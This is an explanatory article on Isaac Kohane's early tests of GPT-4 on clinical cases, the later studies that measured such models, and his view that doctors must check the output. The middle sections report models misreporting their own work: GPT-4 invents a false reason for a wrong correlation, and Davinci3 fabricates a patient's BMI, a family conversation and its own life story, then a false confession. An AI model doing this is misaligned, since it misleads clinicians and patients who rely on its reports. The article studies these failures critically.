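# Isaac Kohane's tests of GPT-4 on clinical cases and his "trust but verify" view

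## How Kohane came to test GPT-4, and the cases he gave it

Isaac "Zak" Kohane is a pediatric endocrinologist (a doctor for children's hormone disorders) and a computer scientist. He chairs the Department of Biomedical Informatics at Harvard Medical School and edits NEJM AI, an offshoot of the New England Journal of Medicine. In autumn 2022 he became one of the first doctors to try GPT-4, a large language model built by OpenAI. A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue text, and GPT-4 can hold a conversation and answer questions. Kohane spent the months before its public release in March 2023 giving it clinical problems, and he reported the results in a book whose fourth chapter is titled "Trust but Verify". His view is roughly that doctors should use the model because it is good enough at medicine, but that it makes enough mistakes that they have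 to check its answers.

Kohane grew up in Switzerland and came to the United States at 17 to study biology at Brown University, where he also took up computing. Medical school was a shock because nobody in his family was a doctor and he had expected a science, but found what he calls a noble profession. He left for a few years in the 1980s to do a PhD in computer science, when expectations for artificial intelligence in medicine were very high. In *Episode 36* (2023) of the rare-disease podcast Few & Far Between, he recalled MIT professors predicting that everyone would soon be obsolete, followed by a slump so bad that he stopped using the words "artificial intelligence". His thesis adviser at MIT, Peter Szolovits, told him to finish his clinical training. According to the show notes on the podcast site Peter Attia MD, Szolovits gave this advice because clinicians were not giving him much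 respect. Kohane trained in pediatrics and then pediatric endocrinology, and returned to computing with a lab at the children's hospital in Boston.

Kohane had heard big promises before when Peter Lee emailed him in October 2022. Lee ran Microsoft Research and had earlier chaired the computer science department at Carnegie Mellon. He wrote that he could not reveal the subject but that a phone call would be worth it. On the phone, he made Kohane's secrecy a condition. Lee had learned of the project only at the end of that summer, from Microsoft's technology chief Kevin Scott and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, who wanted to know what the new system might mean for health care. Lee later told an audience at Harvard's Countway Library that he knew too little medicine to judge, so he looked for someone who knew more. Kohane said at the same event that he first wondered what Lee was up to.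 Lee then gave him direct access to GPT-4.

The system still had the code name Davinci3. OpenAI had given it no special medical training, yet Lee, Goldberg and Kohane report in *The AI Revolution in Medicine* that GPT-4 correctly answered more than 90 percent of the questions they took from the US medical licensing exam. Nobody outside the company could tell which medical texts had gone into its training, and Kohane expected doctors to object to that. The system also kept changing, so nobody can now repeat his tests on the same model. He said that by April 2023 the GPT-4 he was using was no longer the one he had first used the previous October.

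Kohane wrote the book with Lee and Carey Goldberg, a medical journalist, and it came out in spring 2023 with a foreword by Altman. That line-up is awkward for a book assessing an OpenAI product, since Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI. Lee acknowledged the problem at Countway Library, saying he had worried that readers would take the book for Microsoft marketing. In a note, the authors state that Harvard Medical School, Microsoft and OpenAI had no editorial control. There is no reason to doubt this, but the companies provided the access to GPT-4, and Lee was a Microsoft vice president.

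### How he tested it

Kohane tested GPT-4 mostly by using it. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Revolution in Medicine with Dr. Isaac Kohane*, a podcast interview from April 2023, he says he went through "literally hundreds of different scenarios", only a few of which reached the book. He played a doctor at various points in a patient's care, from first screening through management to billing codes. He also asked friends what they had recently asked their own doctors and typed those questions in. For research, he listed the parts of clinical and laboratory work, with the questions each could raise, and went down the list. He says the model did wonderfully in some areas and was clearly not ready in others.

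Kohane has described no scoring protocol for these tests, such as a fixed list of cases, an independent judge or a count of hits and misses. The book shows only a handful of dialogues from a pool of hundreds, so readers cannot work out a success rate. Because GPT-4 words its answer differently each time, Lee and colleagues could have rerun a prompt and printed the best version. Lee writes that the dialogues are mostly first responses, and the authors' note adds that they often shortened the answers but never altered them. This precaution against cherry-picking answers doesn't address how they chose the cases.

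Kohane defended this way of working by arguing that a randomized trial, the usual standard in medicine, is a poor fit for a general-purpose model. A conversation that starts with a patient's cough can end up anywhere in medicine, he said, so a proper trial would have to cover every disease. A result from Boston would not carry over to China, which has almost no primary care. He pointed to the programs that predicted who would die of COVID in early 2020, which performed completely differently at hospitals a few hundred miles apart. A model also changes after its trial, unlike a drug. His interviewer, Nathan Labenz, asked why researchers couldn't give the model to one population and not another, then see who ends up healthier. Kohane answered that patients and doctors in the comparison group would use it anyway, and that differences between the two health systems would hide any effect of the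 model.

These are reasonable objections to a trial of whether GPT-4 makes a population healthier. They are much weaker objections to the simpler test of running the model on a set of cases with known answers and counting how many it gets right, as other researchers later did.

In one of his smaller tests, Kohane asked GPT-4 why a low white blood cell count between midnight and 8 a.m. is associated with far worse outcomes than the same count during the day. Shaywitz (2023) recounts the test in *Welcome to the AI Irruption*, from a conversation with Kohane at Harvard. Kohane says most data scientists without medical training miss the explanation, which is that doctors draw blood in the middle of the night when a patient is in trouble, so the timing of the test matters far more than the count. GPT-4 gave this explanation as its top suggestion. But Kohane and two colleagues had published on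 the effect in 2018, well before GPT-4's training ended, so the model may have been recalling the explanation more than working it out.

### The newborn

The best-known case comes from Kohane's specialty. During his training, nursery staff called him to see a newborn with a small phallus, an opening at its base, and no testes that anyone could feel.

Those findings fit a genetic boy whose penis did not finish forming, so that the urethra opens too low, and whose testes have not come down. They also fit a genetic girl, with ovaries and a uterus, whose outer genitals took a male shape because of male hormones (androgens) in the womb. Early in pregnancy, the outer genitals are the same in both sexes. If a girl is exposed to enough androgen, her clitoris swells to resemble the head of a penis and her labia minora fuse into what looks like its shaft. A doctor can't tell these babies apart by looking,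 and leaving the diagnosis unresolved is dangerous because some of the causes also deprive the child of hormones it needs to survive.

Kohane described the findings to GPT-4 and asked what it would do next. It proposed a workup, the sequence of examinations and tests by which a doctor narrows down a diagnosis, and he typed in each result as they went along:

- Imaging came first. An ultrasound looks for internal organs, and this baby had ovaries and no testes. That makes the second story much the likelier one and raises the question of where the androgens came from.
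- Hormone tests came next. In a newborn girl the usual source of excess androgen is her own adrenal glands, which sit above the kidneys, and blood levels can show whether they are overproducing and at which step their chemistry has gone wrong.
- From there GPT-4 went on to a molecular diagnosis, 11-hydroxylase deficiency. That names the particular enzyme at fault, which a genetic test can confirm.

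The adrenal gland turns cholesterol into the hormone cortisol in a series of steps, each with its own enzyme, and 11-hydroxylase carries out the last one. If that enzyme fails, the gland makes little cortisol. The pituitary gland, at the base of the brain, responds to low cortisol by stimulating the adrenals more strongly, so they grow and the compounds made before the blocked step build up. Some of those compounds are turned into androgens instead. Doctors call this family of enzyme defects congenital adrenal hyperplasia, hyperplasia meaning overgrowth.

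Doctors tell these disorders apart by checking which substances have built up. A block at the enzyme 11-hydroxylase leaves a lot of 11-deoxycortisol, which the enzyme should have converted. Much more often the block is one step earlier, at 21-hydroxylase, and 11-deoxycortisol stays low. The distinction matters for the child because the more common defect can cause life-threatening salt loss in a baby, while the rarer one tends to make the body retain salt and raises blood pressure. Kohane does not give the hormone levels he typed in when he discusses the case in interviews, so it is hard to judge from those interviews how strongly the levels already pointed to the answer.

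Business Insider's *The newest version of ChatGPT passed the US medical licensing exam* (2023) gets the rarity of the disease slightly wrong. It calls congenital adrenal hyperplasia a 1 in 100,000 condition, which is the usual figure for the 11-hydroxylase form that GPT-4 diagnosed. Congenital adrenal hyperplasia as a whole is several times more common, at something like 1 in 15,000 births, and nearly all cases are the 21-hydroxylase form.

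Kohane told the Countway Library audience that at some point in the case GPT-4 suggested something he thought was wrong. When he objected, it described a rare circumstance in which the suggestion would be right. He granted that but said his own hypothesis was still more probable, and GPT-4 agreed. He does not say what the suggestion was. Doctors often settle differences this way, accepting that both explanations are possible and considering the more common one first. Kohane missed this kind of exchange later, when OpenAI's further training had made the model blander. The final agreement may not mean much, though, because language models often change their answers when a user pushes back, and Kohane knew the answer.

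GPT-4's response also included concerns about the parents and about how to bring the child into the discussion later. Kohane told Shaywitz that, on the surface, GPT-4 was behaving like one of the most sensitive doctors he had ever met, but that there was no guarantee that it was one.

The level of the conversation impressed him most. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he would be surprised if even one of 100 random doctors could have done it. That is probably fair, but Kohane's own colleagues would be a harder comparison, because the workup for ambiguous genitalia is a standard sequence in pediatric endocrinology and is set out in textbooks. The real baby's diagnosis was also long settled. The person at the keyboard knew it, chose which findings to mention and how to word them, and could supply every result at once. No one had to notice that a finding mattered, wait three days for a laboratory,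 or act while unsure. The case does show that GPT-4 could work coherently through several steps of a rare diagnosis, which few people expected of a language model in 2022. But one case can't establish how often GPT-4 would manage it, and Kohane had by then also seen it make things up.

### Picking the gene

Another of Kohane's tests came from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a group of US hospitals that takes on patients other doctors couldn't diagnose. Kohane leads its coordinating center. He says that with genome sequencing and the right experts, the network finds an answer in about 34 percent of cases. Sequencing often produces a list of mutated genes that could each plausibly be the cause, and someone then has to work out which one is.

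Kohane gave GPT-4 such a list and asked it to choose a gene. Its first choice was the gene that the network's researchers had independently identified through laboratory work, which included modeling the mutation in a fruit fly. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the list had five genes, but at a Countway Library event within weeks of that interview, he said ten. He may have been describing two cases, or one case from memory. He said at the event that the result was unpublished, and no publication seems to have followed.

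This is a better test than the newborn case in one respect, because the laboratory finding was unpublished and the model could not have read it. But it is weak statistical evidence. If the candidates were equally plausible, a blind guess would be right one time in five or one in ten, depending on which account is correct, and nobody knows how many other lists he tried. When researchers later tested this kind of gene-ranking on many rare-disease patients, GPT-4 without extra help was about 30 percent accurate, which was better than the other language models they compared.

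### What happened when others counted

In 2023 Zahir Kanjee, Byron Crowe and Adam Rodman published in JAMA the first well-known count of correct diagnoses, using GPT-4 on 70 of the New England Journal of Medicine's case conferences, which are difficult real cases that the journal prints as puzzles for doctors. GPT-4's first diagnosis matched the final one in 27 cases (39 percent), and the right answer was somewhere on its list in 45 (64 percent). That is a respectable score on cases chosen to be hard for doctors, but much lower than a reader would expect from Kohane's newborn case.

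Results were worse on children's cases. In January 2024, Joseph Barile and colleagues reported in JAMA Pediatrics that ChatGPT had gotten 83 of 100 published pediatric cases wrong. In 11 of those 83, its answer was related to the right one but too broad. People often contrast this result with Kohane's pediatric success. The comparison calls for some caution because the name ChatGPT by then covered both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a bad score for GPT-3.5 would be little evidence about GPT-4, which Kohane used.

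Both results are now out of date. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 of the New England Journal cases into a test much closer to Kohane's own exercise. The model starts with a short description, has to ask questions or order tests, and gets only the findings it asks for. OpenAI's o3 model, inside a Microsoft program that made it act as a panel of doctors, reached the right diagnosis in up to 85.5 percent of cases. Practicing physicians who took the same test averaged 20 percent, though they had to work without colleagues, reference books or a search engine, and a generalist would normally send such cases to a specialist. So a newer model has succeeded at the kind of stepwise workup that amazed Kohane in 2022, over hundreds of cases and with no expert choosing what to reveal. But these were still written-up cases, in which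 someone who knew the diagnosis had already gathered the relevant facts.

Undiagnosed patients are a harder and more realistic test, and models score lower on them. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *AI tools could shorten ‘diagnostic odyssey’ for patients with rare diseases* (2025) describes a study by Cathy Shyr and colleagues that tested whether language models could identify the final diagnoses of patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, the same pool that Kohane drew on. The models' success rates were 13.3 and 10.0 percent, against 5.6 percent for past clinical review. That is about double, but the clinical figure is a historical rate, not the result of a direct comparison under equal conditions, and other estimates of it are higher. According to Harvard Medical School's *Can AI Solve Medical Mysteries?*, expert reviewers can diagnose as many as 11 percent of the patients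 referred to the network each year just by closely reading laboratory results and doctors' notes. The models seem about as good as a careful expert by that measure, which would still be useful because careful experts are scarce.

The largest recent result for children comes from Boston Children's Hospital, published in June 2026 in the journal that Kohane edits. Before turning to unsolved cases, the team checked its method on patients whose diagnoses were already known. TechInformed's *Boston Children's uses AI to diagnose previously unsolved rare diseases* reports that an OpenAI reasoning model found the correct gene and variant in 48 of 51 solved cases, the correct diagnosis in 45 of 57 neuromuscular cases, and the correct gene in all 15 cases of a third set. In the first two sets, an answer counted only if the model got it right on two separate runs. These tests improve on Kohane's gene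 test by reporting how many cases the model was given, and its success rate ranged from 79 to 100 percent across the three sets.

OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) reports that experts working with the model then re-examined 376 unsolved cases and found leads for 18 diagnoses, a little under 5 percent. Specialists reviewed the model's output, so this part did not test the model alone. The yield is low partly because these families had already been through sequencing and specialist review without an answer, and some may have diseases that no one has described yet. The team also found seven "rediscoveries", cases in which someone elsewhere had already identified the cause but the local research record did not include it. Those seven may be the most convincing results, because the answer was already known but the team did not have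 it during the search.

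## The errors and fabrications he found

The book that reports Kohane's successful tests also reports many failures. Lee ran most of the well-known failed tests, often on Davinci3, the version that came before the public GPT-4. Some of the failures were miscalculations. Others were fabrications (also called hallucinations), which are false statements that a model presents as fact. These appeared in medical notes and in what the model wrote about itself. The model also sometimes ignored part of an instruction without mentioning it.

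### A wrong correlation and a false excuse

In one test, Kohane gave GPT-4 a patient's salt intake and systolic blood pressure (the higher number in a reading) for ten consecutive days. Salt rose from about 106 to 999 milliequivalents a day, and blood pressure from about 101 to 130. Kohane probably made the figures up, since 999 milliequivalents is about 58 grams of table salt, several times what people normally eat. GPT-4's printed replies contain no comment on the high salt intake.

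He first asked whether the salt had caused the rise in blood pressure. GPT-4 replied that the data could not show this, because something else might explain the rise, and that a controlled study would give a stronger answer. This is correct, because any two quantities that rise over the same ten days will be correlated, whatever the reason.

He then asked how strongly the two were correlated. The usual measure is the Pearson correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely pairs of numbers follow a straight line. A value of 1 means that they lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship. The formula is

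r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x is a day's salt intake, y is that day's blood pressure, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. The top of the fraction grows when high-salt days are also high-pressure days. The bottom adds up the squared distances from each average and scales the result so it can't exceed 1.

GPT-4 gave a correlation of 0.88. Kohane said he had calculated 0.97 and asked why its figure was so different. GPT-4 suggested that he might have entered the data wrongly, made a mistake in his calculation, used a different formula such as Spearman's rank correlation, or rounded differently along the way. None of these explanations fits. Spearman's formula uses only the order of the numbers, and both series rise every day, so it would give exactly 1. Ordinary rounding doesn't turn 0.88 into 0.97 either.

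Kohane then pasted in his code for R, a statistics program, and the output, 0.9709835. GPT-4 thanked him, said it had forgotten to square one of the terms in the sum of squared deviations, and added that it now got 0.97 too.

In the book, Lee and colleagues raise the possibility that GPT-4 made this reason up. The printed data make that close to certain, because no single missing square gives 0.88. The squared deviations are in the denominator, and nearly all of them are much bigger than the unsquared ones, so forgetting to square one would have shrunk the denominator and pushed the correlation above 0.97. (One deviation is so close to zero that squaring it makes no visible difference.) For 11 of the 20 terms, the result would even be above 1, which is impossible for a correlation.

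My best reading of the arithmetic would be the dull one: GPT-4 probably never did the calculation.

GPT-4 had no calculator in this exchange, so it likely produced a number of about the right size and later gave the kind of reason a student might give for a slip. Its claim that it now got 0.97 is also doubtful, because Kohane had just typed in that number. Business Insider listed "forgetting to square a term in an equation" among GPT-4's math mistakes, reporting a made-up excuse as the actual error.

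### Invented details in a medical note

Lee gave Davinci3 the transcript of a doctor's visit with Meg, a 20-year-old runner who appears to have anorexia, and asked for a medical note. The doctor measured her height as 5 feet 5 inches and weighed her facing away from the scale, but never said the weight aloud. Davinci3 wrote that she was severely underweight, with a body mass index (BMI) of 14.8, which nothing in the transcript supports. At her height, that BMI would mean she weighed about 89 pounds.

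A separate session of GPT-4 flagged the BMI as missing from the transcript, but treated it as a figure someone had calculated. According to Lee, Bubeck and Petro (2023), in *Benefits, Limits, and Risks of GPT-4 as an AI Chatbot for Medicine*, the user then supplied a weight of 87 pounds and asked for a corrected note. The new note included the weight but kept the invented BMI of 14.8, when the correct figure is about 14.5.

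The note also records that the doctor discussed possible hospitalization with Meg and her mother, an error the second session did not list. In the transcript, the doctor only proposes bringing the mother in, and the conversation ends there. This is arguably worse than the BMI error, because a later reader would believe that the family had already heard about hospitalization.

Doctors often notice a mistake because something looks odd, so these plausible errors are hard to catch. Any doctor who had met Meg would question a BMI of 48, but 14.8 is about what one would expect. Language models learn to produce text that resembles what usually appears in a given place, so even their wrong answers tend to look right.

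A cruder example comes from *Microsoft Bing outperforms five other generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, a comparison of chatbots on a Belgian medical exam. Asked about a 40-year-old woman's risk of having a child with Down syndrome, ChatGPT put it at "approximately 1 in 100 or 10%". A careful reader can catch this error because the two figures differ by a factor of ten, but Meg's first note had no second number to check against.

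Small numerical errors matter in medicine because doctors use numerical thresholds and calculate doses. American psychiatrists class anorexia as extreme when an adult's BMI is below 15, which at Meg's height is about 90 pounds, so the invented figure put her just past that threshold. Doctors also set many drug doses by weight, especially for children. If a chart overstates a child's weight by a third, a dose calculated from it will be a third too high, and the prescription may still look normal.

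### A false life story

Lee's best-known example of fabrication began with sensible answers about metformin, a common diabetes drug. When the user asked Davinci3 how it had learned so much, it replied that it had a master's degree in public health, had volunteered with diabetes charities and had a family history of diabetes. When the user challenged it about the degree, it said it had been "just messing around, trying to sound impressive" and had looked the information up on Google.

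The second answer was also false, because the standalone chatbot had no internet connection, as GeekWire noted in its report on a lecture by Lee. The model's admission of one fabrication therefore contained another, much as in Kohane's correlation test. This makes a model's explanation of its own mistakes unreliable.

Lee suspects that this tendency is related to the model's ability to imagine what a patient is thinking and feeling. That is speculation, but it makes some sense, because a person who knew a lot about metformin might well have that background. The version released in March 2023 no longer produced the false life story or the invented BMI when Lee's team reran the same prompts, but this is weak evidence of how it would do on new ones.

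Davinci3 could also ignore part of an instruction without saying so. Lee asked it to rewrite a poem with internal rhyme in every line, and it left the last line without any. It said that the line was too important to change, but only after he pointed out the omission. A similar error in a medical summary would leave out a symptom, and nobody would know to look for it.

### Arguing back, and agreeing too much

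Kohane came to see the early model's stubbornness as impressive, and it made him trust the model more. In Microsoft Research's *The AI Revolution in Medicine, Revisited*, a 2025 podcast with his coauthors, he recalled a "knockdown, drag-out fight" with it over some biology questions, in which he cited references.

A doctor who has seen GPT-4 object, as Kohane also did in the newborn case, has some reason to value its agreement, since agreement from a model that agrees with everything is worthless. But its willingness to argue is evidence that it is right only if it argues more when it is right than when it is wrong. In the correlation test it argued while wrong, and Kohane does not say who won the biology dispute. Lee drew nearly the opposite lesson from the correlation test, that users should be especially alert when GPT-4 tells them they are the ones making a mistake.

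The quality of GPT-4's objection is probably a better guide than the fact that it objected. An expert can check a specific claim about biology against the literature, but GPT-4's objections to the 0.97 were generic and would fit almost any disagreement about a statistic. It had not checked them against the ten pairs of numbers available to it.

Lee, Goldberg and Kohane did not foresee sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. "We missed this problem of sycophancy," Lee said on the podcast, adding that the early model was, if anything, the reverse. He thinks sycophancy is somehow related to training models to follow instructions faithfully, something the early version did badly. Goldberg wondered whether some sycophancy might help persuade patients to do what is good for them, and suggested testing it. Kohane was warier of charm in general, because he had learned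 in medical school that some of the most popular doctors are liked for their empathy and are not necessarily the best.

A sycophantic model is a serious problem when a doctor uses it to catch errors, because it may agree with the doctor's own mistake. Since Kohane was right, his test can't show whether GPT-4 agreed with him because of his evidence or just because he persisted. He could have found out by insisting on a wrong correlation and seeing whether it agreed with that too.

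### How often models fabricate now

By 2025 Kohane considered fabrication less of an issue for doctors. He told Microsoft Research that the rate was falling, and that doctors mostly use these models to jog their memory or think through a patient's case, then judge the answer independently. Lee agreed that rates had dropped dramatically in the basic models, but said the newer reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, were then fabricating more.

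Evidence on medical questions is somewhat at odds with Lee's remark. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, tested 11 models on seven tasks. Prompting models to reason step by step significantly reduced hallucinations in 86 percent of the comparisons, and raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 87.6 percent to more than 97 percent. This suggests that reasoning itself is not the problem, though it doesn't refute Lee, because prompting a model to reason is different from training a reasoning model. Models built for medicine did worse than general ones, with a median of 51 percent of responses free of hallucination, against 77 percent for the general models.

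The rate depends heavily on the task and on what researchers count. On the Belgian exam, 7 percent of GPT-4's answers contained hallucinations. Kornblith (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, found them in 42 percent of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits, and 47 percent of the summaries left out relevant information. A summary counts as containing a hallucination even if only one of its many statements is invented. If a model invents something in 2 percent of its sentences, independently each time, a 25-sentence summary has about a 40 percent chance of containing at least one invention. Most of the errors in the emergency summaries were minor, averaging 0.57 on a seven-point scale of potential harm, but three could have caused permanent harm or worse.

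Measured error rates also depend on what counts as a fabrication. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) cites earlier rates of 15 to 35 percent for clinical notes and objects that such studies often count ordinary medical inference as fabrication. The objection is fair, and most doctors would accept "anorexia" in Meg's note as an inference from the transcript, but it doesn't apply to the BMI or the conversation with her mother.

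Some hallucination rates reported in 2026 are still high. Using automatic keyword matching, *HalluCXR* (2026) found hallucinations in about 71 percent of chest X-ray outputs from both GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models have since replaced both, and reading an image is a different task from summarizing a conversation. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) is closer to Lee's example. It summarizes a study by Bodanki and colleagues of a tool built into hospital records. Doctors found the tool easy to use, but it hallucinated 12 percent of the time and ignored most of the patient record.

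Kohane's optimism is reasonable for the use he described, in which a doctor asks a question and already knows enough to judge the answer. It is harder to extend to notes, which go into a record that other people will rely on. Kohane said on the same podcast that he had seen no technology spread faster than the tools that listen to a visit and draft the note. Gefen (2026), in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, describes a patient who agreed to such a tool and then herself caught the error when her medical letter reported a drug habit she had never had.

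## Why he says a doctor must check the output

Kohane makes two claims in the book that seem to conflict. He writes that GPT-4 performs clinically "better than many doctors I've observed", a line Business Insider quoted just before publication. He also writes that "GPT-4 cannot be used in medical settings without direct human supervision", a sentence Shaywitz (2023) highlights in a review, *New Book Contemplates How Generative AI Will Serve Man*. People usually call this requirement keeping a human in the loop, meaning that a person reviews a model's output before anyone acts on it.

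The first claim compares GPT-4 with doctors, who vary widely in quality. When Labenz read him both statements on The Cognitive Revolution, Kohane answered with an old joke that the person who graduates last in a medical school class is called "doctor". He is convinced that GPT-4 could bring the weaker half of doctors much closer to the stronger half. At Countway Library, he described a friend whose spouse had a doctor at a Harvard hospital who really understood the illness, then saw others who didn't.

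The second claim is about GPT-4's mistakes. Even a mediocre doctor shares a lot of common sense with the patient, and Kohane thinks nobody can assume this of GPT-4. It can discuss a hard case at an expert level and then, when the stakes are high, defend a mistake or dismiss something the patient cares about. The two claims are compatible because a system can give better answers than many doctors on most cases and still occasionally make errors that almost no doctor would make.

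But Kohane also says that the more you know, the more you can get out of GPT-4. The doctors with the most to gain from it are then probably the least able to catch its mistakes, which is a problem if they are the ones checking its output.

### Trial, trainee, partner, torchbearer

The "Trust but Verify" chapter of the book by Lee and colleagues considers four models for bringing GPT-4 into medicine. In the contents list, the headings for the first two, "The trial?" and "The trainee?", have question marks.

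Under the trial model, GPT-4 would be tested like a drug. This already works for narrow medical AI, such as programs that look for eye disease in photographs of the retina. Topol (2026), in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, calls better reading of medical images, validated in randomized trials, AI's most significant contribution to medicine so far. Kohane thinks GPT-4 is too broad to test this way, and that any result would be hard to generalize because hospitals differ and the model constantly changes. Greenspun, a friend of two of the authors, summarizes the point in a review: an individual doctor probably couldn't be approved through a drug-style trial either. Kohane accepts that somebody will run such trials, with thousands or hundreds of thousands of patients, and that a trial could test GPT-4 on one narrow job like screening, though a program built for that job might do it better.

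Labenz proposed giving the model to one population and not another, with the RAND Health Insurance Experiment in mind. That study, which began in the 1970s, randomly assigned thousands of people to insurance plans that either made all care free or charged patients part of the cost, and compared their health over several years. Kohane thought a GPT-4 version would be good for little beyond "cocktail party conversation", because people in the comparison group would use the model too and because health systems differ.

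His objection about health systems applies only to a trial that gives GPT-4 to one system and withholds it from another. If researchers randomly assign individual doctors within one system, differences between systems can't explain the result. Leakage into the comparison group is still a problem, but it usually makes a benefit look smaller than it is, so a trial that found a benefit despite leakage would be informative.

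Medicine assesses people using the trainee model. In Microsoft Research's *Navigating medical education in the era of generative AI*, Lee reads aloud a passage from the book that describes this as the usual approach to "multipurpose talent". GPT-4 does very well on the licensing exam, but Kohane argues that medical exams don't test for human common sense and values because they take them for granted. His example is a cancer patient who wants to attend a wedding in six months and might prefer a better chance of being healthy at the wedding to a better chance of living an extra year. Exam scores don't show that a model would handle that conversation well.

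The wedding example is good but slightly unfair to GPT-4, because a doctor wouldn't know about the wedding without asking either. The exams are written on the assumption that a doctor will think to ask and will change the plan after hearing the answer. Researchers could test a model for this by giving it patients with preferences they reveal only if asked.

By 2025 Kohane had moved considerably from the book's blanket requirement that a doctor check the output. Lee told Microsoft Research that he was still skeptical of licensing AI as if it were a doctor, since licensing assumes that the candidate is human and cares about life. Kohane replied by asking what the alternative was. Doctors who rarely perform a procedure have worse results than those who do it all the time, yet nobody requires them to do a minimum number. He said that perhaps a model should work under supervision at first and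 then alone once "it's done a thousand of them", but added that no good environment for testing this exists.

In 2023, Kohane recommended that doctors use a model as a partner. During his training, doctors met after clinic to go through the afternoon's patients, and a colleague would ask whether someone had thought of a particular test. Sometimes the doctor hadn't, and phoned the patient. Financial pressure has since ended these meetings. Kohane wants a model to take the colleague's place by listening to the visit, reading the record and pointing out, for example, that the patient has already had a test or that a better drug exists. He calls it a sidekick that is "meticulous, completely up to date, ever vigilant, and sometimes wrong", so the doctor has to evaluate its suggestions.

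The torchbearer would find new treatments by itself, but Kohane writes in the book that GPT-4 can't yet come up with hypotheses about treatments that clinical trials would be likely to support. He told Labenz that the model's knowledge is greatest on subjects people discuss a lot, and that it has little to learn from when few people have written about a subject. He was judging GPT-4 in 2023, and his assessment is weak evidence about current models.

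### What checking consists of

The partner model depends on the doctor evaluating the output, most simply by comparing it with what the doctor knows and with the original source. The book by Lee and colleagues opens with a fictional resident, Kristen Chan, who asks GPT-4 about a patient whose condition is rapidly worsening. GPT-4 suggests a drug and cites a study. Chan orders the drug, then checks the study and the patient's latest blood counts, and gives the infusion only after finding that both support the suggestion.

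This is a sensible way to check. But a few paragraphs later, in the publisher's advance sample, Kristen asks about a patient with myeloma (a blood cancer), and GPT-4 suggests a trial. When a nurse asks it to summarize the research, it gives results for melanoma (a skin cancer). Nobody in the scene notices the error, and the authors presumably missed it too.

A second example comes from a chapter on GPT-4's usefulness with paperwork. GPT-4 explains an insurance notice on which the insurer allowed $116.62 and paid $102.23, leaving the patient to pay $24.39. But the difference between the first two amounts is $14.39. The rest of the notice adds up only if the allowed amount was $126.62, so either the notice or GPT-4 has a digit wrong. The book prints the explanation without comment. A simple subtraction would have revealed the error, but the explanation reads so smoothly that few people would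 think to check the arithmetic.

Doctors can also ask GPT-4 to explain why it chose an answer, then look for a bad step or look up a claim. But in Kohane's salt test, the model's account of its own calculation was almost certainly invented, so this check has limits. Explanations also did little to help clinicians in a larger study, which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues reported in JAMA in 2023. They gave 457 clinicians descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure, some with predictions from an image-reading AI. Without AI predictions, the clinicians diagnosed 73 percent correctly. Predictions from a deliberately biased AI cut their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and adding pictures of what the AI had based its predictions on barely reduced that loss. A written explanation may work better than a highlighted X-ray, but it can also be more persuasive when it is wrong.

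The third method is to give the transcript to a fresh session of GPT-4 and ask it to find errors. Lee recommends a separate session because GPT-4 seems to have trouble admitting a mistake in the same conversation. A new session immediately recognized the false life story from the metformin conversation. Lee imagines a permanent "AI verifier" that would check the doctor, the patient and the AI assistant.

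The fresh session that reviewed Meg's note shows that an AI check is far from a solution. It flagged the invented BMI, but its other two complaints were wrong. It said the doctor had not specified any signs of malnutrition or heart trouble, or which blood tests to order. In the transcript, the doctor mentions downy hair and an irregular heart rhythm, and says the tests will check electrolytes and blood count. Lee and colleagues repeat the mistake about the signs in their journal article, so human review of the AI check also failed.

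A second reviewer helps most when it misses different errors from the first. If a doctor and a fresh session each overlook one error in five, and their misses are unrelated, together they overlook one in 25. In practice both are likely to miss the most plausible errors, so together they will overlook more than that. Lee concludes that people will always have to review the output, whatever else checks it.

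Careful review can also use up the time the model was supposed to save. Kohane noticed this in early studies of AI-drafted letters to patients, where it wasn't clear that doctors who reviewed the letters as intended saved any time.

### The trials that others ran

Despite Kohane's doubts, researchers did run randomized trials of doctors using these models. Ethan Goh and colleagues published the best-known early one in JAMA Network Open in October 2024. They gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases, and randomly assigned half of them to use GPT-4 along with their usual references. Graders scored the doctors' reasoning as well as their final diagnoses. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who didn't have it.

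This result is awkward for the partner model. GPT-4 could give much better answers, but the doctors who could consult it got almost none of the benefit. Some of them seem to have used it like a search engine. The doctors had no training in prompting it, whereas the researchers wrote careful prompts for the run without doctors.

Later trials had better results. In a 2025 trial in Nature Medicine, Goh's group gave 92 doctors cases that asked what to do next for a patient, with no single right answer. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher, about as well as GPT-4 alone, and spent about two minutes longer on each case. Training may matter even more. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave doctors in Pakistan 20 hours of instruction in using AI. In the trial that followed, those with GPT-4o scored 71 percent, compared with 43 percent for those with ordinary references. The model alone still did better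 on average, but the doctors using it beat it in about 31 percent of cases, often where context or a warning sign mattered. This partly supports Kohane's claim that a doctor adds something, although a doctor who can't recognize those cases will also overrule the model when it is right.

All of these trials used written cases, and none tested anything like the wedding decision. They show that doctors often fail to improve on the model's diagnosis, but not that a model can be left to decide what a patient would want.

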